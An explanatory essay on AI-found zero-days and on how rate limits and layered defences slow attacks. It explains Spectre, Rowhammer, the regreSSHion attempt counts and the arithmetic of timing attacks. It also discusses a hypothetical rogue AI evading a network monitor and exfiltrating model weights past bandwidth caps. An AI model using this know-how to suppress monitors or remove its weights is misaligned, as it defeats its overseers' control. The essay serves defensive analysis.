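# AI discovery of zero-day exploits, and how far rate limits and layered defences contain them

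## What zero-days, side channels and layered defences are

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists. Criminals and intelligence services prize these flaws because even a careful owner who installs every update remains vulnerable. Finding and exploiting them has long required scarce expertise. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that their language model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to.

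A flaw is only the start of a break-in, because system owners also use other protections, some of which limit how fast an attacker can act. How much these would slow a capable AI depends on the flaw, the protection and the attacker's goal.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to make the system do something its owner did not allow. Plenty of flaws never lead to an exploit. For sixteen years, FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, had a flaw that let a specially built video make the program write a few bytes outside its allotted memory and crash. Carlini and colleagues, whose model found the flaw, thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how many break-ins they make possible.

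Once the maker knows about a flaw and publishes a fix, the zero-day becomes an N-day, a public flaw, usually with a patch, that remains on every machine whose owner has not yet updated. Carlini and colleagues point out that an N-day is in some ways more dangerous than a zero-day, because the patch shows an attacker where to look. Owners are also slow to update. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

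Zero-days detected in use are few by comparison. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 for Google's threat intelligence group. The true number must be higher, since nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull this mean below zero even if most flaws were not exploited until after their patches came out.

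An exploitable flaw may not be enough for an attack, because modern systems carry mitigations, protections that leave a flaw in place but make it harder or impossible to exploit. For example, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, places its own code and data at a random position in memory (kernel address space layout randomisation, or KASLR). An attacker whose flaw allows writing into kernel memory then doesn't know where to write, and a flaw that only allows reading kernel memory is of little use alone. With both, the attacker can find the record that sets user privileges and overwrite it. An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits, each crossing a boundary that the others cannot. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates the skill of turning a flaw into a building block, such as a way to read forbidden memory, from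 the skill of combining the blocks into a complete attack.

### The stages of an intrusion

The first machine an attacker reaches seldom holds what they want. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses the term initial access for the phase in which attackers try to get into an organisation's internal network. The methods it lists include targeted phishing, using a valid account, and exploiting a flaw in a device at the network's edge. Intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, illustrate the later stages. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes how these intrusions usually proceed.

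The group starts by studying the target's network and staff. It then gains first access through a flaw, either an N-day or a zero-day, in an internet-facing device such as a router or firewall.

The group next looks for an administrator's credentials, because an ordinary foothold gives an intruder few privileges. It often exploits another flaw in the operating system or a network service to get them, but sometimes it does not need to. In one confirmed case, the intruders probably entered through an unpatched firewall and found a network administrator's account that should not have been stored on the device.

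The group uses a valid administrator's password to move from machine to machine, a stage known as lateral movement. It logs in through the same remote desktop service that staff use, until it reaches the domain controller, the server that manages the accounts on a Windows network. There it steals a copy of the account database, which holds every password in hashed form (a scrambled value that a computer can check a guess against but cannot simply read back). It probably cracks the passwords on its own equipment. In some victims' networks, the agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years.

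An intruder could have used a zero-day at any of these stages, whether to break into the edge device, gain higher privileges, move to a neighbouring machine or read a database without permission. But Volt Typhoon used a password instead throughout the second half of the intrusion, which was harder to detect because a login with the right password looks legitimate.

The breach statistics show the same mixture. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, excluding those caused by staff error or misuse, and credential abuse for 13%. Counting credential abuse at any point in the attack, not just the first step, raises its share to 39%, according to Passwork, a password-manager vendor that reviewed Verizon's report. Kutscher reports a similar figure for exploits in Mandiant's cases, 32% of intrusions in 2025, with voice phishing (talking someone into granting access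 over the telephone) second at 11%. In Mandiant's cloud cases, however, exploits made up only 6% of initial entries, against 23% for voice phishing and 16% for stolen credentials, SecurityWeek reports. All these figures come from cases that somebody noticed and investigated, and "exploits" includes both N-days and zero-days. Still, it seems safe to say that eliminating software flaws would reduce the number of break-ins but leave a great many.

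### How Spectre reads a secret

Some attacks don't need an ordinary programming mistake. A side channel is a measurable by-product of computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, that reveals secret data. Spectre is a family of side-channel attacks on processors. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Horn and colleagues confirmed that every processor they tested that uses speculative execution was vulnerable to Spectre, including designs from Intel, AMD and ARM.

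Processors use speculative execution because memory is slow. A program constantly reaches branches, points where the next instruction depends on a test, such as whether a requested item lies inside a list. The value needed for the test may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. A modern processor saves its state, predicts the outcome from how the branch went before, and runs ahead, sometimes by hundreds of instructions, while it waits for the value. It keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise it discards them and returns to the saved state. Engineers assumed this was safe because the program never receives the wrong results.

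The attack works because throwing away the results does not empty the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare the processor to a hiker who takes a wrong turn and walks back, leaving footprints in the mud.

1. The attacker has the victim's code run many times with permitted requests, so that the processor comes to expect the test to pass. The attacker also makes sure that the value the test depends on is out of the cache, and so will be slow to arrive.
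2. The attacker sends a request that points outside the list, at a secret elsewhere in the victim's memory.
3. The processor guesses that the test will pass, runs ahead and reads the secret.
4. Still running ahead, it uses one bit of the secret to choose which of two memory locations to load. The chosen location enters the cache.
5. The real answer to the test arrives. The processor discards everything it did on the wrong guess, but the location stays in the cache.
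6. The attacker reads the location that stands for a 1 and times the read. A fast read means that the location was in the cache and the bit was 1. A slow read means that the bit was 0.

The attacker then starts again with the next bit. The original attack by Kocher and colleagues read a whole byte per round by giving each of the byte's 256 possible values its own location and checking which location loaded quickly.

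The attack depends on the timing in the last step, where a read from the cache and a read from main memory differ by a few nanoseconds. A precise clock on the same machine can measure that difference, but the readings of a clock at the far end of a network connection vary too much, by microseconds to milliseconds. A remote attacker therefore needs signal amplification, which means arranging the memory accesses so that one tiny difference triggers many more, until the total is large enough for a less precise clock to measure. The attacker also has to repeat the measurements, which takes time.

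Researchers describe side-channel attacks by their leakage rate, the number of secret bits recovered per second or per hour at a stated accuracy. Measured rates range from about 10 kilobytes a second on a local machine to 120 bits an hour in an early attack on a cloud service. Whether a rate is slow depends on the secret. Recovering a 256-bit encryption key takes a little over four minutes at one bit a second and more than four hours at one bit a minute, which may still be fast enough for an attacker.

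Spectre has limits that a typical software exploit lacks. It can read memory but not write to it, so it cannot take over a machine by itself. It reaches only memory that the victim program could read, and the attacker must either run code on the victim's processor or make the victim run suitable code. In an intrusion, Spectre is useful for stealing credentials, because a leaked password or key is as useful as one stolen by phishing. It is also hard to classify as a zero-day or an N-day. It has been widely known for years, yet no single patch removes it, because the weakness comes from how fast processors work. Kocher and colleagues expected a sound solution to need new processor designs.

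### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests, attempts, measurements or bytes a system allows in a given time, and its effect depends heavily on which of these it caps.

The familiar kind of rate limit caps failed logins, for example by locking an account for a while after five wrong passwords. This works well against someone guessing passwords at the login page, but does nothing against someone who already has the right one. It also does nothing against Volt Typhoon's offline cracking, because the attackers test their guesses on their own computers without going through the login page.

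Other limits cap requests or computing time. Cloudflare Workers is a service that runs programs from many customers side by side on shared servers. At the time of Schwarzl and Pedersen's research, a program could use up to 30 seconds of processor time and send up to 1,000 requests each time it was invoked. Cloudflare has since raised both figures. The service also restricts clock precision by stopping the clock a program can see while that program is computing. The effect is similar to a cap on attempts, because the attacker learns less from each measurement and needs more of them.

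A cap on outgoing bytes slows the removal of stolen data, so stealing a large database can take weeks. But a password is a few dozen bytes long and fits under almost any cap that leaves the network usable.

Every kind of cap applies to a single unit, such as one account, one network address or one run of a program. If an attacker can easily get another account or start another run, the cap still limits each one but does much less to limit the total.

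### Layers, friction and hard barriers

Defence in depth means placing several protections in series, so that an attacker must defeat each of them. Cloudflare Workers, for example, gives each customer's program its own region of memory, surrounds the software that runs the programs with a two-layer sandbox, and moves suspicious-looking programs into their own processes.

If three layers of defence each stop nine attacks in ten, and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. But the layers may not fail independently. An administrator's password opens many of them at once, because each is designed to let administrators in. An attacker may also target the software beneath the layers. Kutscher describes ransomware groups attacking the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer. From there they can disable all the machines at once, whatever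 defences each has inside it.

Some layers add friction, which makes an attack slow, tedious or expensive. Cloudflare's stopped clock does this. An attacker can still use a clock elsewhere on the internet and repeat the measurement until the noise averages out, but this takes longer. Other layers are hard barriers, which block an action however many times the attacker tries, unless the barrier itself has a flaw. Memory protection keys, a processor feature Cloudflare began using in September 2025, are one example. They tie regions of memory to keys and refuse any access made with the wrong one. Schwarzl and Pedersen do not present this as a complete fix for Spectre, because the processor offers only a limited number of keys and the software has to manage them carefully.

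The line between the two is not always clear. Carlini and colleagues count KASLR, the random placement of the Linux kernel in memory, among the hard barriers, but they also describe exploit chains that get past it using a flaw that reveals the kernel's location. The test that Spectre circumvents also looked like a hard barrier. No number of out-of-range requests would have made the program reveal the secret, but the weakness was in the processor underneath. A hard barrier is therefore one that repeated attempts alone won't defeat, though someone may still find a way round it.

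This is why an AI attacker could matter in two ways. One that never tires could weaken defences that rely on friction, as Carlini and colleagues expect. One that is good at finding flaws could also get through barriers, since barriers fail because of flaws. The first question is whether AI systems can find the flaws. The second is whether, despite caps and layered defences, they can use those flaws to build the chain, cross the network and get the secret out before the secret loses its value or somebody shuts them out.

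## The argument over whether an AI could break into any network

In 2022 an anonymous engineer joined an online discussion of AI risk to dispute an assumption that most of the other participants shared. They assumed that an AI much better than people at computer security could get into almost any machine, if necessary through faults in the hardware. A standard example was an attack called Rowhammer. The engineer replied that Rowhammer requires so many preconditions on the target machine that it is nearly useless as a weapon. The engineer claimed to have had a career building hardware and software systems, but nobody could verify this, so the argument has to rest on its list of preconditions, which anyone can examine.

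### What Rowhammer needs

Main memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells laid out in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller restores it in every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. A program that reads one row often enough between two refreshes can change the charge in a neighbouring cell and so flip a bit it isn't allowed to change, whereas Spectre can only read memory. If the flipped bit belongs to a page table, the record of which memory each program may use, the attacker may be able to take control of the machine.

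*Nethammer* (Lipp, Gruss and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which bit flips began at 43,000 to 139,000 memory accesses within one refresh interval. Memory cells have since shrunk, which makes them easier to disturb, and the most vulnerable chip in later tests needed only 9,600 accesses.

The engineer's list starts with knowledge of the hardware. A skilled attacker can often meet this condition by finding out what the target runs on and buying the same model to practise on. Research also keeps expanding the range of hardware that can be attacked. *ρHammer* (2025) describes bit flips on two recent generations of Intel processor where earlier methods had produced none, and an attack that corrupts page tables. Still, an attack that works on one machine often fails on the next. *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated test on volunteers' computers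 that found flips in only 12.5% of 1,006 datasets from 822 systems. Many of the datasets perhaps came from people at a hacker conference where the team had asked for help, so the sample is not random. The figure also depends on how good the test was. Heckel and colleagues think that solving any one of several open technical problems could double the number of susceptible systems. *Rowhammer in the Wild*, a talk on the same study by Heckel, Adamsky and Gruss, calls nearly every memory generation from DDR3 to DDR5 vulnerable to Rowhammer.

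The attacker must also know the software, including the operating system, and where in memory the valuable bit lies. A skilled attacker can meet these requirements too, because anyone can study an operating system, and researchers have found ways to place a page table in a part of memory where they already know a bit will flip.

The target also has to run the attacker's code. *Thunderhammer* (2025) notes that researchers have typically demonstrated Rowhammer from code with few privileges on the target machine, including code in virtual machines and browsers. A cloud server meets this condition because it runs other people's programs, and any laptop whose owner browses the web meets it too. A controller that runs one fixed program from read-only memory does not meet it, however long the attacker keeps trying.

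The code also needs to run without interruption, for anything from minutes to days by the engineer's estimate. An AI can wait that long, but the attack works only if the target lets the same strange sequence of reads continue, as many machines would. The time needed may also be short, since *ρHammer* reports an average of 187,000 bit flips a minute on one older processor generation, although most of those flips would be useless to an attacker.

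The remaining conditions concern the target's own protections. Servers often use error-correcting memory, which repairs any single flipped bit, and some systems also scrub their memory, regularly reading all of it and repairing any errors they find. The engineer granted that researchers had beaten this combination, but only when they knew the exact correction method and a scrub took hours. A small device can scrub its memory much faster. Some safety-critical systems also run three computers that compare results and follow the majority. If the right flip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in one computer in a given second, it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given pair of them at once. Repeated attempts might overcome those odds if failures went unnoticed, but each one shows up as a disagreement between the computers. An attack on an ordinary machine also risks detection,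 because flipping bits more or less at random tends to crash the system, and somebody may then investigate.

An AI with enough skill and patience can supply the knowledge on the list and some of the time required, but it can't use either to make a target run foreign code or ignore its own errors. That still leaves many ordinary computers open to attack in principle, more than the engineer's tone suggested.

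The engineer also argued that eight years of Rowhammer papers had produced no known attack on a real victim. This is decent evidence that the attack is impractical for people, but weaker evidence about an AI, because human attackers have had easier options, such as phishing, and an attacker with plenty of expert labour might choose differently.

### Nethammer and the power of a traffic limit

Lipp and colleagues had already described an attack, Nethammer, that doesn't require running code on the target. The attacker sends a flood of small network packets, and the target's operating system reads the same few memory locations each time it handles one. These reads have to reach main memory rather than the cache, so the attack works only on systems that bypass the cache while handling packets or restrict the network code to a small part of it. Some cloud servers impose this restriction to stop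 one customer from slowing down the others.

A connection of 500 megabits a second can deliver about a million minimum-size packets a second. If handling each packet reads one memory location six times, the target makes about 393,000 accesses in each 64-millisecond interval, well above the 43,000 to 139,000 accesses in earlier experiments. On a desktop computer with a specially chosen network driver, Lipp and colleagues saw a bit flip every 350 milliseconds, or up to 10,000 an hour. One server processor with a restricted cache produced 45 flips an hour, and another produced about 10 in four hours. A phone produced none in twelve hours. Its network adapter handled less than 16 megabits a second, and the team thought that more than 200 would probably have been enough.

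An attacker using Nethammer can't control which bits flip. In the experiments, one machine would no longer start, another rejected every login until someone rebooted it, and others froze. The engineer compared this to operating in a place with high radiation, which seems fair given these results.

But Lipp and colleagues worked out how a random flip could help an attacker if valuable data filled most of the memory. One of their examples is a server that tells browsers which security certificates their owners have revoked. If revocation records fill its memory, each flip has a 0.125% chance of making some revoked certificate valid again. An attacker would need about 800 flips on average, which would take five minutes at the desktop's rate and almost eighteen hours at 45 an hour. Nearly all the other flips would damage other records, so the operator would have a good chance of noticing. Their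 other example looks worse for the defender, because on a server where public keys fill 80% of the memory, almost four flips in five would damage a key, and an attacker can sometimes compute a private key that matches the damaged version.

The engineer answered that a network switch defeats Nethammer if it drops unexpected traffic or just limits its rate. This is right, because each refresh restores the charge in the memory cells, so disturbance from one interval does not add to the next. A limit of 50 megabits a second would cut the accesses in the example to about 39,000 per interval, below the lowest of the earlier thresholds, and the attack would fail however long it ran. By contrast, a Spectre attacker keeps the result of every measurement and averages them, so limiting the rate of measurements only slows the attack.

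The rate limit has to hold over periods as short as the refresh interval, because an average taken over a minute allows brief bursts. It also has to fall as memory chips become easier to disturb. For a chip whose bits flip after 9,600 accesses, it would need to be roughly four times tighter again. A satellite or an industrial controller can work within such a limit, but a public web service that has to accept heavy traffic from strangers probably cannot, and would need error-correcting memory or more careful handling of the cache, both of which Lipp and colleagues recommend.

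### Complexity and what the attacker controls

The opposing claim extends well beyond Rowhammer: only a superintelligence could build a complicated system that would hold against a superintelligent attacker. One argument for this is that attacks can cross layers that engineers check separately. For example, varying the speed of a hard drive can send data from a computer with no network connection to a microphone in the room. The changes in speed look harmless to someone reviewing the software, as does the microphone to someone reviewing the hardware.

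The claim also draws on the experience of a practitioner with about 25 years in computer security, who said in another discussion that a skilled team of testers, given reasonable time and no artificial rules, will almost always take over the organisation that hired them. According to the practitioner, the hardening of the previous decade or two had made break-ins harder without much reducing the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. Human attackers are limited by a shortage of time, expertise and motivation, and a capable AI would be less short of all three. The practitioner added that defences that work by slowing attackers down are designed for attackers who work at human speed. All this is one person's testimony, though it comes from someone who had done this kind of work.

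Sceptics replied that the public record is skewed towards successful attacks. Researchers build careers on showing that attacks are possible, and journalists rarely report failed exploits or organisations that were never breached. This is a good reason to discount the number of published attacks. It is a weaker objection to the practitioner's point, because a company that hires testers learns about their failures as well as their successes.

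Both sides accepted that a very simple system can be safe. A machine that plays perfect noughts and crosses and does nothing else gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit. The engineer made the same case for useful equipment, such as a controller with its program in read-only memory, no user accounts, no browser, and a network connection that accepts only short encrypted messages in a fixed format. An attacker without the key cannot send it anything it will process.

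The harder case was a system that watches network traffic for signs of a rogue AI and shuts down the computers it runs on. Such a monitor has to read whatever the AI sends and interpret it in complicated ways, and it probably needs frequent updates. One participant thought this made it hackable almost by definition. The engineer disagreed, on the grounds that what matters is how much the attacker controls, and sketched a design to show it:

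- Many separate machines inspect the traffic. Any of them might fall to a malicious message.
- Each one can raise an alarm only by filling in a fixed form on a small attached device, which encrypts the form and sends it on.
- The alarms go to a supervisor machine that has no connection to the outside network. Its builders can test it against every kind of message that the form allows.
- Each inspecting machine also sends a signal about a hundred times a second, so a crash shows up at once.

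An attacker who took over one of the inspecting machines could send a false alarm or suppress a true one, but could not easily reach the supervisor. This is a real gain, because handling hostile input in one place need not expose the whole system. But a rogue AI might need only to suppress the alarm. The engineer admitted this and noted that a monitor that failed to recognise the AI would also raise no alarm, without any hacking, so the detector's accuracy might matter more than its security. The other participant replied that an attacker could still compromise the monitor through its updates by targeting the people who write them. A monitor that never takes updates avoids this risk, but it works only if its builders got a very hard problem right the first time.

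I think the engineer is right to test a claim by asking what the attacker can control, but the other side has a more accurate picture of ordinary networks. Offices can't do without mail servers, browsers and document viewers, which are built to process material from strangers. Still, the superintelligence argument is hard to use as a claim that defence is impossible. If the attacker is assumed to find every flaw, the outcome depends only on whether every complex system contains one that matters, which the assumption doesn't settle. For an AI that finds many flaws but not all of them, the outcome depends on how long it needs to get through each barrier and how soon somebody notices, and nobody in these debates had numbers for either.

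### Why one zero-day does not open every network

A zero-day usually affects one product, and often only some versions or settings of it. An exploit for one maker's firewall does not work on another maker's, and the firewall is only the first of several boundaries an attacker must cross.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that every network has three boundaries, each network picks one of four equally common products for each boundary, and the choices are independent. An attacker with an exploit for one product at each boundary can get all the way through one network in 64. Doubling the supply to two products at each boundary raises the share to one in eight, and exploits for all four let the attacker through every network. Variety among products therefore protects well against an attacker with a few zero-days but poorly against one with many. This makes it important to know whether Anthropic's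 claim about zero-days in every major operating system and browser extends to firewalls, databases and other products.

Shared software weakens the protection further. Products from different companies often contain the same free components, such as FFmpeg, the video library with the sixteen-year-old flaw. If all four firewalls in the example ran on the same operating system kernel, one exploit might open them all, provided the flaw was in a part of the kernel that network traffic reaches. The practitioner made the same point about layers inside one machine, where a single kernel flaw can defeat access rules, sandboxes and user accounts together. An attacker also may not need to cross every boundary, since taking over a database program already gives access to the contents of the database.

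How closely real networks resemble the example depends on how much code their products share and how many of their boundaries accept the same administrator's password.

### Whether flaws are sparse or plentiful

Whether fixing flaws can deplete an attacker's supply depends on how many flaws there are. The security writer Bruce Schneier made this argument in a 2014 essay on whether US government hackers should fix the flaws they discover or exploit them. If flaws are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable part of the total, and enough fixes will leave attackers with little. If they are plentiful, fixing one hardly matters, because an attacker can find another. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that find vulnerabilities, uses Schneier's terms and calls the question of which is true open.

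The older evidence is mixed. Ozment and Schechter, in a 2006 study that Lbath and colleagues cite, found a decline in the rate at which flaws were reported in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after years of audits. Rescorla found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software in 2005. The results may be compatible, because OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually hard, and a program that gains new code as fast as people repair the old will not run out of flaws. A decline alone could mean either that few flaws remain or that people have found most of the ones their methods can detect. In the second case, a stronger searcher could find more flaws in the same code, and a study of human auditors can't show how many.

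Another approach is to estimate how many flaws exist from how often two people find the same one. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws at random in one program. They should have about 50 in common if the program has 200 flaws, but only about one if it has 10,000. Ablon and Bogart estimated in 2017, for the RAND Corporation, that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a constant rate, a secret flaw would have a 25% chance of being rediscovered within five years and a 50% chance within about twelve.

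Such a low rate could mean that flaws are plentiful, or that they are few but so hard to find that two people rarely find the same one. Real searches are also not random, because people with similar tools look in similar places. Many copies of one AI model, or several models with similar training, might overlap much more than independent experts do.

There are signs that this has started. Lbath and colleagues report that the maintainers of Linux now ask finders to treat any bug discovered with a language model as already public. They also report that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the web language PHP within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, but I would not rely on 5.7% for flaws that current models can find.

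Much of the usual practice in handling flaws depends on rediscovery being rare. A finder typically gives the maker 90 days to prepare a patch before publishing the details, which is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. If AI systems find the same flaws within weeks, 90 days is too long. But more overlap also makes each patch more useful. A patch seldom removes a flaw that a particular attacker holds when rediscovery is rare, but is much more likely to do so if defenders and attackers search with similar models.

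If exploitable flaws are sparse, it makes sense for defenders to run the best available models over important code before attackers do and fix every flaw the models find. Some practitioners expect the current surge in discoveries to end once this work is complete, though public records from 2026 show no sign yet that the flaws are running out. If flaws are plentiful, defenders can never catch up by fixing them one at a time, and their effort is better spent removing whole classes of flaw, deleting unneeded code, and limiting what an attacker gains from any single exploit.

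Patching also works less well in practice than either view assumes. In one older study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw. In another, a patch for software on office computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. So even if flaws are sparse, finding them all would still leave many networks exposed for months.

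## How a rate limit raises the cost of an attack

A network that stays exposed for months needs protection in the meantime, and a rate limit is often the cheapest available. An AI can easily read a million lines of code that a person would find tedious, but a rate limit of ten measurements a second makes both wait equally long, because the target sets the pace. The length of the wait depends on how many measurements, attempts or bytes the attack needs.

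### Reading a secret through noise

Suppose an attacker is using timing to read a secret bit, as in Spectre. Let D be the difference between the average times for a 0 and a 1. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, which is roughly how far a typical measurement is from its average. If s is much larger than D, one measurement reveals almost nothing about the bit, so the attacker measures it n times and takes the mean, which reduces the noise to s/√n.

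The attacker then sets a threshold halfway between the two average times and checks on which side the mean falls. A misreading happens only if the remaining noise pushes the mean by more than D/2 in the wrong direction. To make that rare, D/2 has to equal some number z of standard deviations of the remaining noise, so D/2 = zs/√n. Solving for n gives the number of measurements per bit:

n = (2zs/D)²

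A z-score of 2.33 gives a 1% chance of misreading a bit. To find the total time in seconds, multiply the number of bits by n, the number of measurements needed per bit, and divide by the number of measurements the target allows per second.

Suppose D is 100 nanoseconds and s is 10 microseconds. At a 1% error rate, n is about 216,000, so a 256-bit key takes about 55 million measurements. An attacker allowed 1,000 measurements a second needs about 15 hours. At 10 measurements a second, the attack takes 64 days. An operator who changes keys every month would then replace the key before the attacker had read half of it.

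The attack time is inversely proportional to the permitted measurement rate, but it grows with the square of the ratio of noise to signal. Allowing a tenth as many measurements per second therefore slows the attack tenfold, while making the noise ten times larger slows it a hundredfold. The attacker can also exploit this relationship by amplifying the signal. If amplification makes D a hundred times larger, n falls from 216,000 to about 22, and the key takes about 9 minutes at the same 10 measurements a second. To restore the 64 days, the operator would have to allow only one measurement every 16 minutes, which would make most services useless. The attacker's real gain is smaller, because an amplified measurement usually takes longer.

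An attacker can also replace some of the measurements with computing. A 1% error rate leaves, on average, two or three wrong bits in a 256-bit key. An attacker who has a message encrypted with the key can test every combination of up to five corrected bits, or about 9 billion keys. At a million keys a second, this takes two and a half hours and finds the right key about 95% of the time. Reaching the same reliability through measurement alone would take more than twice as many measurements.

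The formula assumes that the noise in each measurement is independent and constant in size. Real network delays drift during the day and are sometimes very long, so a simple attack may need more measurements than the formula gives. PortSwigger's *New hacking technique overcomes ‘network jitter’ issue* describes cleverer attacks, which may need far fewer because they infer a secret from the order in which responses arrive and so avoid much of the noise in timing each one separately. Researchers had reported one such weakness at least three times on the bug-reporting site HackerOne, but it remained unfixed because the attack seemed infeasible until the researcher Van Goethem built a working version. An estimate from the formula therefore holds only for a particular method of measurement, and an AI that finds a better method could make it out of date.

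### Large secrets and outgoing traffic

Copying a file involves no noise, so the time is the size divided by the rate. A terabyte of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) takes about 93 days to send at 1 megabit a second and a little over two hours at 1 gigabit a second. A 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond even at the slower rate. Their size also protects the weights from side channels. At 10 kilobytes a second, a fast rate for Spectre on a local machine, reading a terabyte would take more than three years.

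In May 2025 Anthropic described a defence based on this arithmetic, which restricts the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. It was one of more than 100 new security controls introduced under the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections for its more capable models. Anthropic called the first version preliminary and considered it more experimental than the other main controls, which followed established practice. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would struggle to remove the weights before being detected.

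The limit and the monitoring depend on each other. A slow transfer gives security staff time to notice it, and a low limit makes a large transfer stand out. Anthropic planned for its security systems to block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Introducing the limits also made the company learn what data normally left its systems, which improved detection in general. But if nobody notices the theft, the limit only delays it. The group Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years, long enough to send out about 20 terabytes at 1 megabit a second.

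The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits. An attacker who finds ten exits, each with its own cap of 1 megabit a second, can send out the terabyte in about nine days. The equipment that enforces the limit has to stay out of the attacker's reach too, since an intruder with the right administrator's password could raise the cap.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not aim to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attack chains from zero-days. An AI with a good supply of zero-days would resemble these groups. The bandwidth limit might still slow such an attacker, because it works the same way however the attacker got in.

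### Ten thousand attempts at regreSSHion

Some exploits work only occasionally, so a cap on attempts can delay them too. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) gives unusually good figures for one such exploit. The security company found a flaw in OpenSSH, a program many administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The flaw let an attacker take full control of a server without a password.

Someone who connects to an OpenSSH server has 120 seconds by default to log in. When the time runs out, a timer interrupts the program and runs a short piece of closing code. In vulnerable versions, this code could change the program's records of which memory was in use. If the interruption came while the program was halfway through updating those records, it left them inconsistent, which an attacker could exploit to run code. Mark Dowd reported the same flaw in 2006 and the developers fixed it, but an edit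 in October 2020 accidentally removed the protection.

The window for the attack is very short, so nearly every attempt misses it. Qualys' first success took about a month. The team then improved its timing until an attack needed about 10,000 tries on average, and its later exploits for two other systems needed about the same number. How long an attack took therefore depended mostly on how many connections each server allowed.

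| System | Unfinished logins allowed at once | Time allowed for each | Tries per minute | Average time to full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, 2005 | 10 | 600 seconds | 1 | About a week |
| Ubuntu, 2006 | 10 | 120 seconds | 5 | 1 to 2 days |
| Debian, 2024 | 100 | 120 seconds | 50 | 6 to 8 hours |

The attack worked fastest on the newest system because that system allowed more unfinished logins at once. Hitting the right moment took only three to four hours. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the equivalent of KASLR for ordinary programs, doubled the number of tries because Qualys could guess the position of the code it needed only half the time. If Qualys had guessed correctly only once in a thousand times, the attack would have taken more than four months. A rate limit therefore makes randomisation much more valuable, because each wrong guess uses up some of the allowance.

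The actual time to success can differ greatly from these averages. Each try succeeds or fails independently, so an attack that takes a week on average has about a 13% chance of succeeding on the first day. On the 2024 system, the attacker has roughly the same chance in the first hour. An operator who notices the attack that early would stop most attempts, but not all.

Qualys tested virtual machines over a fairly stable network connection, and the 2024 system was 32-bit, which few current servers are. ASLR is much stronger on 64-bit systems. Qualys had not finished a 64-bit exploit when it published the flaw, but hoped to build one that would take less than a week per attack. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) counted more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet. Among Qualys' own customers, about 700,000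 internet-facing systems were vulnerable, or 31% of those running OpenSSH. These figures are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could have taken over in practice.

The repaired version (OpenSSH, 2024) also introduced penalties for each source address. If a client repeatedly fails to log in, repeatedly connects without finishing the login, or crashes the server, the server refuses connections from its address for a period such as 30 seconds. Further offences bring longer penalties, up to a maximum. Miller (2024), in *An Analysis of the DHEat DoS Against SSH in Cloud Environments*, expected the server to be able to detect and penalise another attack that leaves logins unfinished. It should be able to do the same to regreSSHion, because every attempt has to let the login time run out.

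### Where rate limits stop working

Per-address penalties work well against an attacker who has few addresses. Suppose the penalties limit each address to one try every twelve minutes. An attacker with a single address would need about 83 days to make 10,000 tries. But an attacker with 600 addresses could make 50 tries a minute, the same rate the 2024 server accepted before the penalties existed.

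Addresses can be very easy to get. In IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, even a home network usually receives 2⁶⁴ of them, about 18 billion billion. OpenSSH lets a server penalise the whole range, but this won't stop an attacker who controls machines on many separate networks. A server can also store only a limited number of offenders. *Call for testing*, a discussion on OpenSSH's mailing list, quotes the two settings for when the list is full. The server can refuse everyone except a few trusted addresses until a penalty expires, or it can drop some penalties early. By default it drops them, which favours the attacker but keeps the server open to its users.

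Attackers can also spread their attempts across targets. Locking accounts after a few wrong passwords does little against someone who tries one common password on 10,000 accounts and would accept access to any of them. For an AI trying to spread through many networks, or a criminal looking for any paying victim, the limit at each target may matter less than the number of targets.

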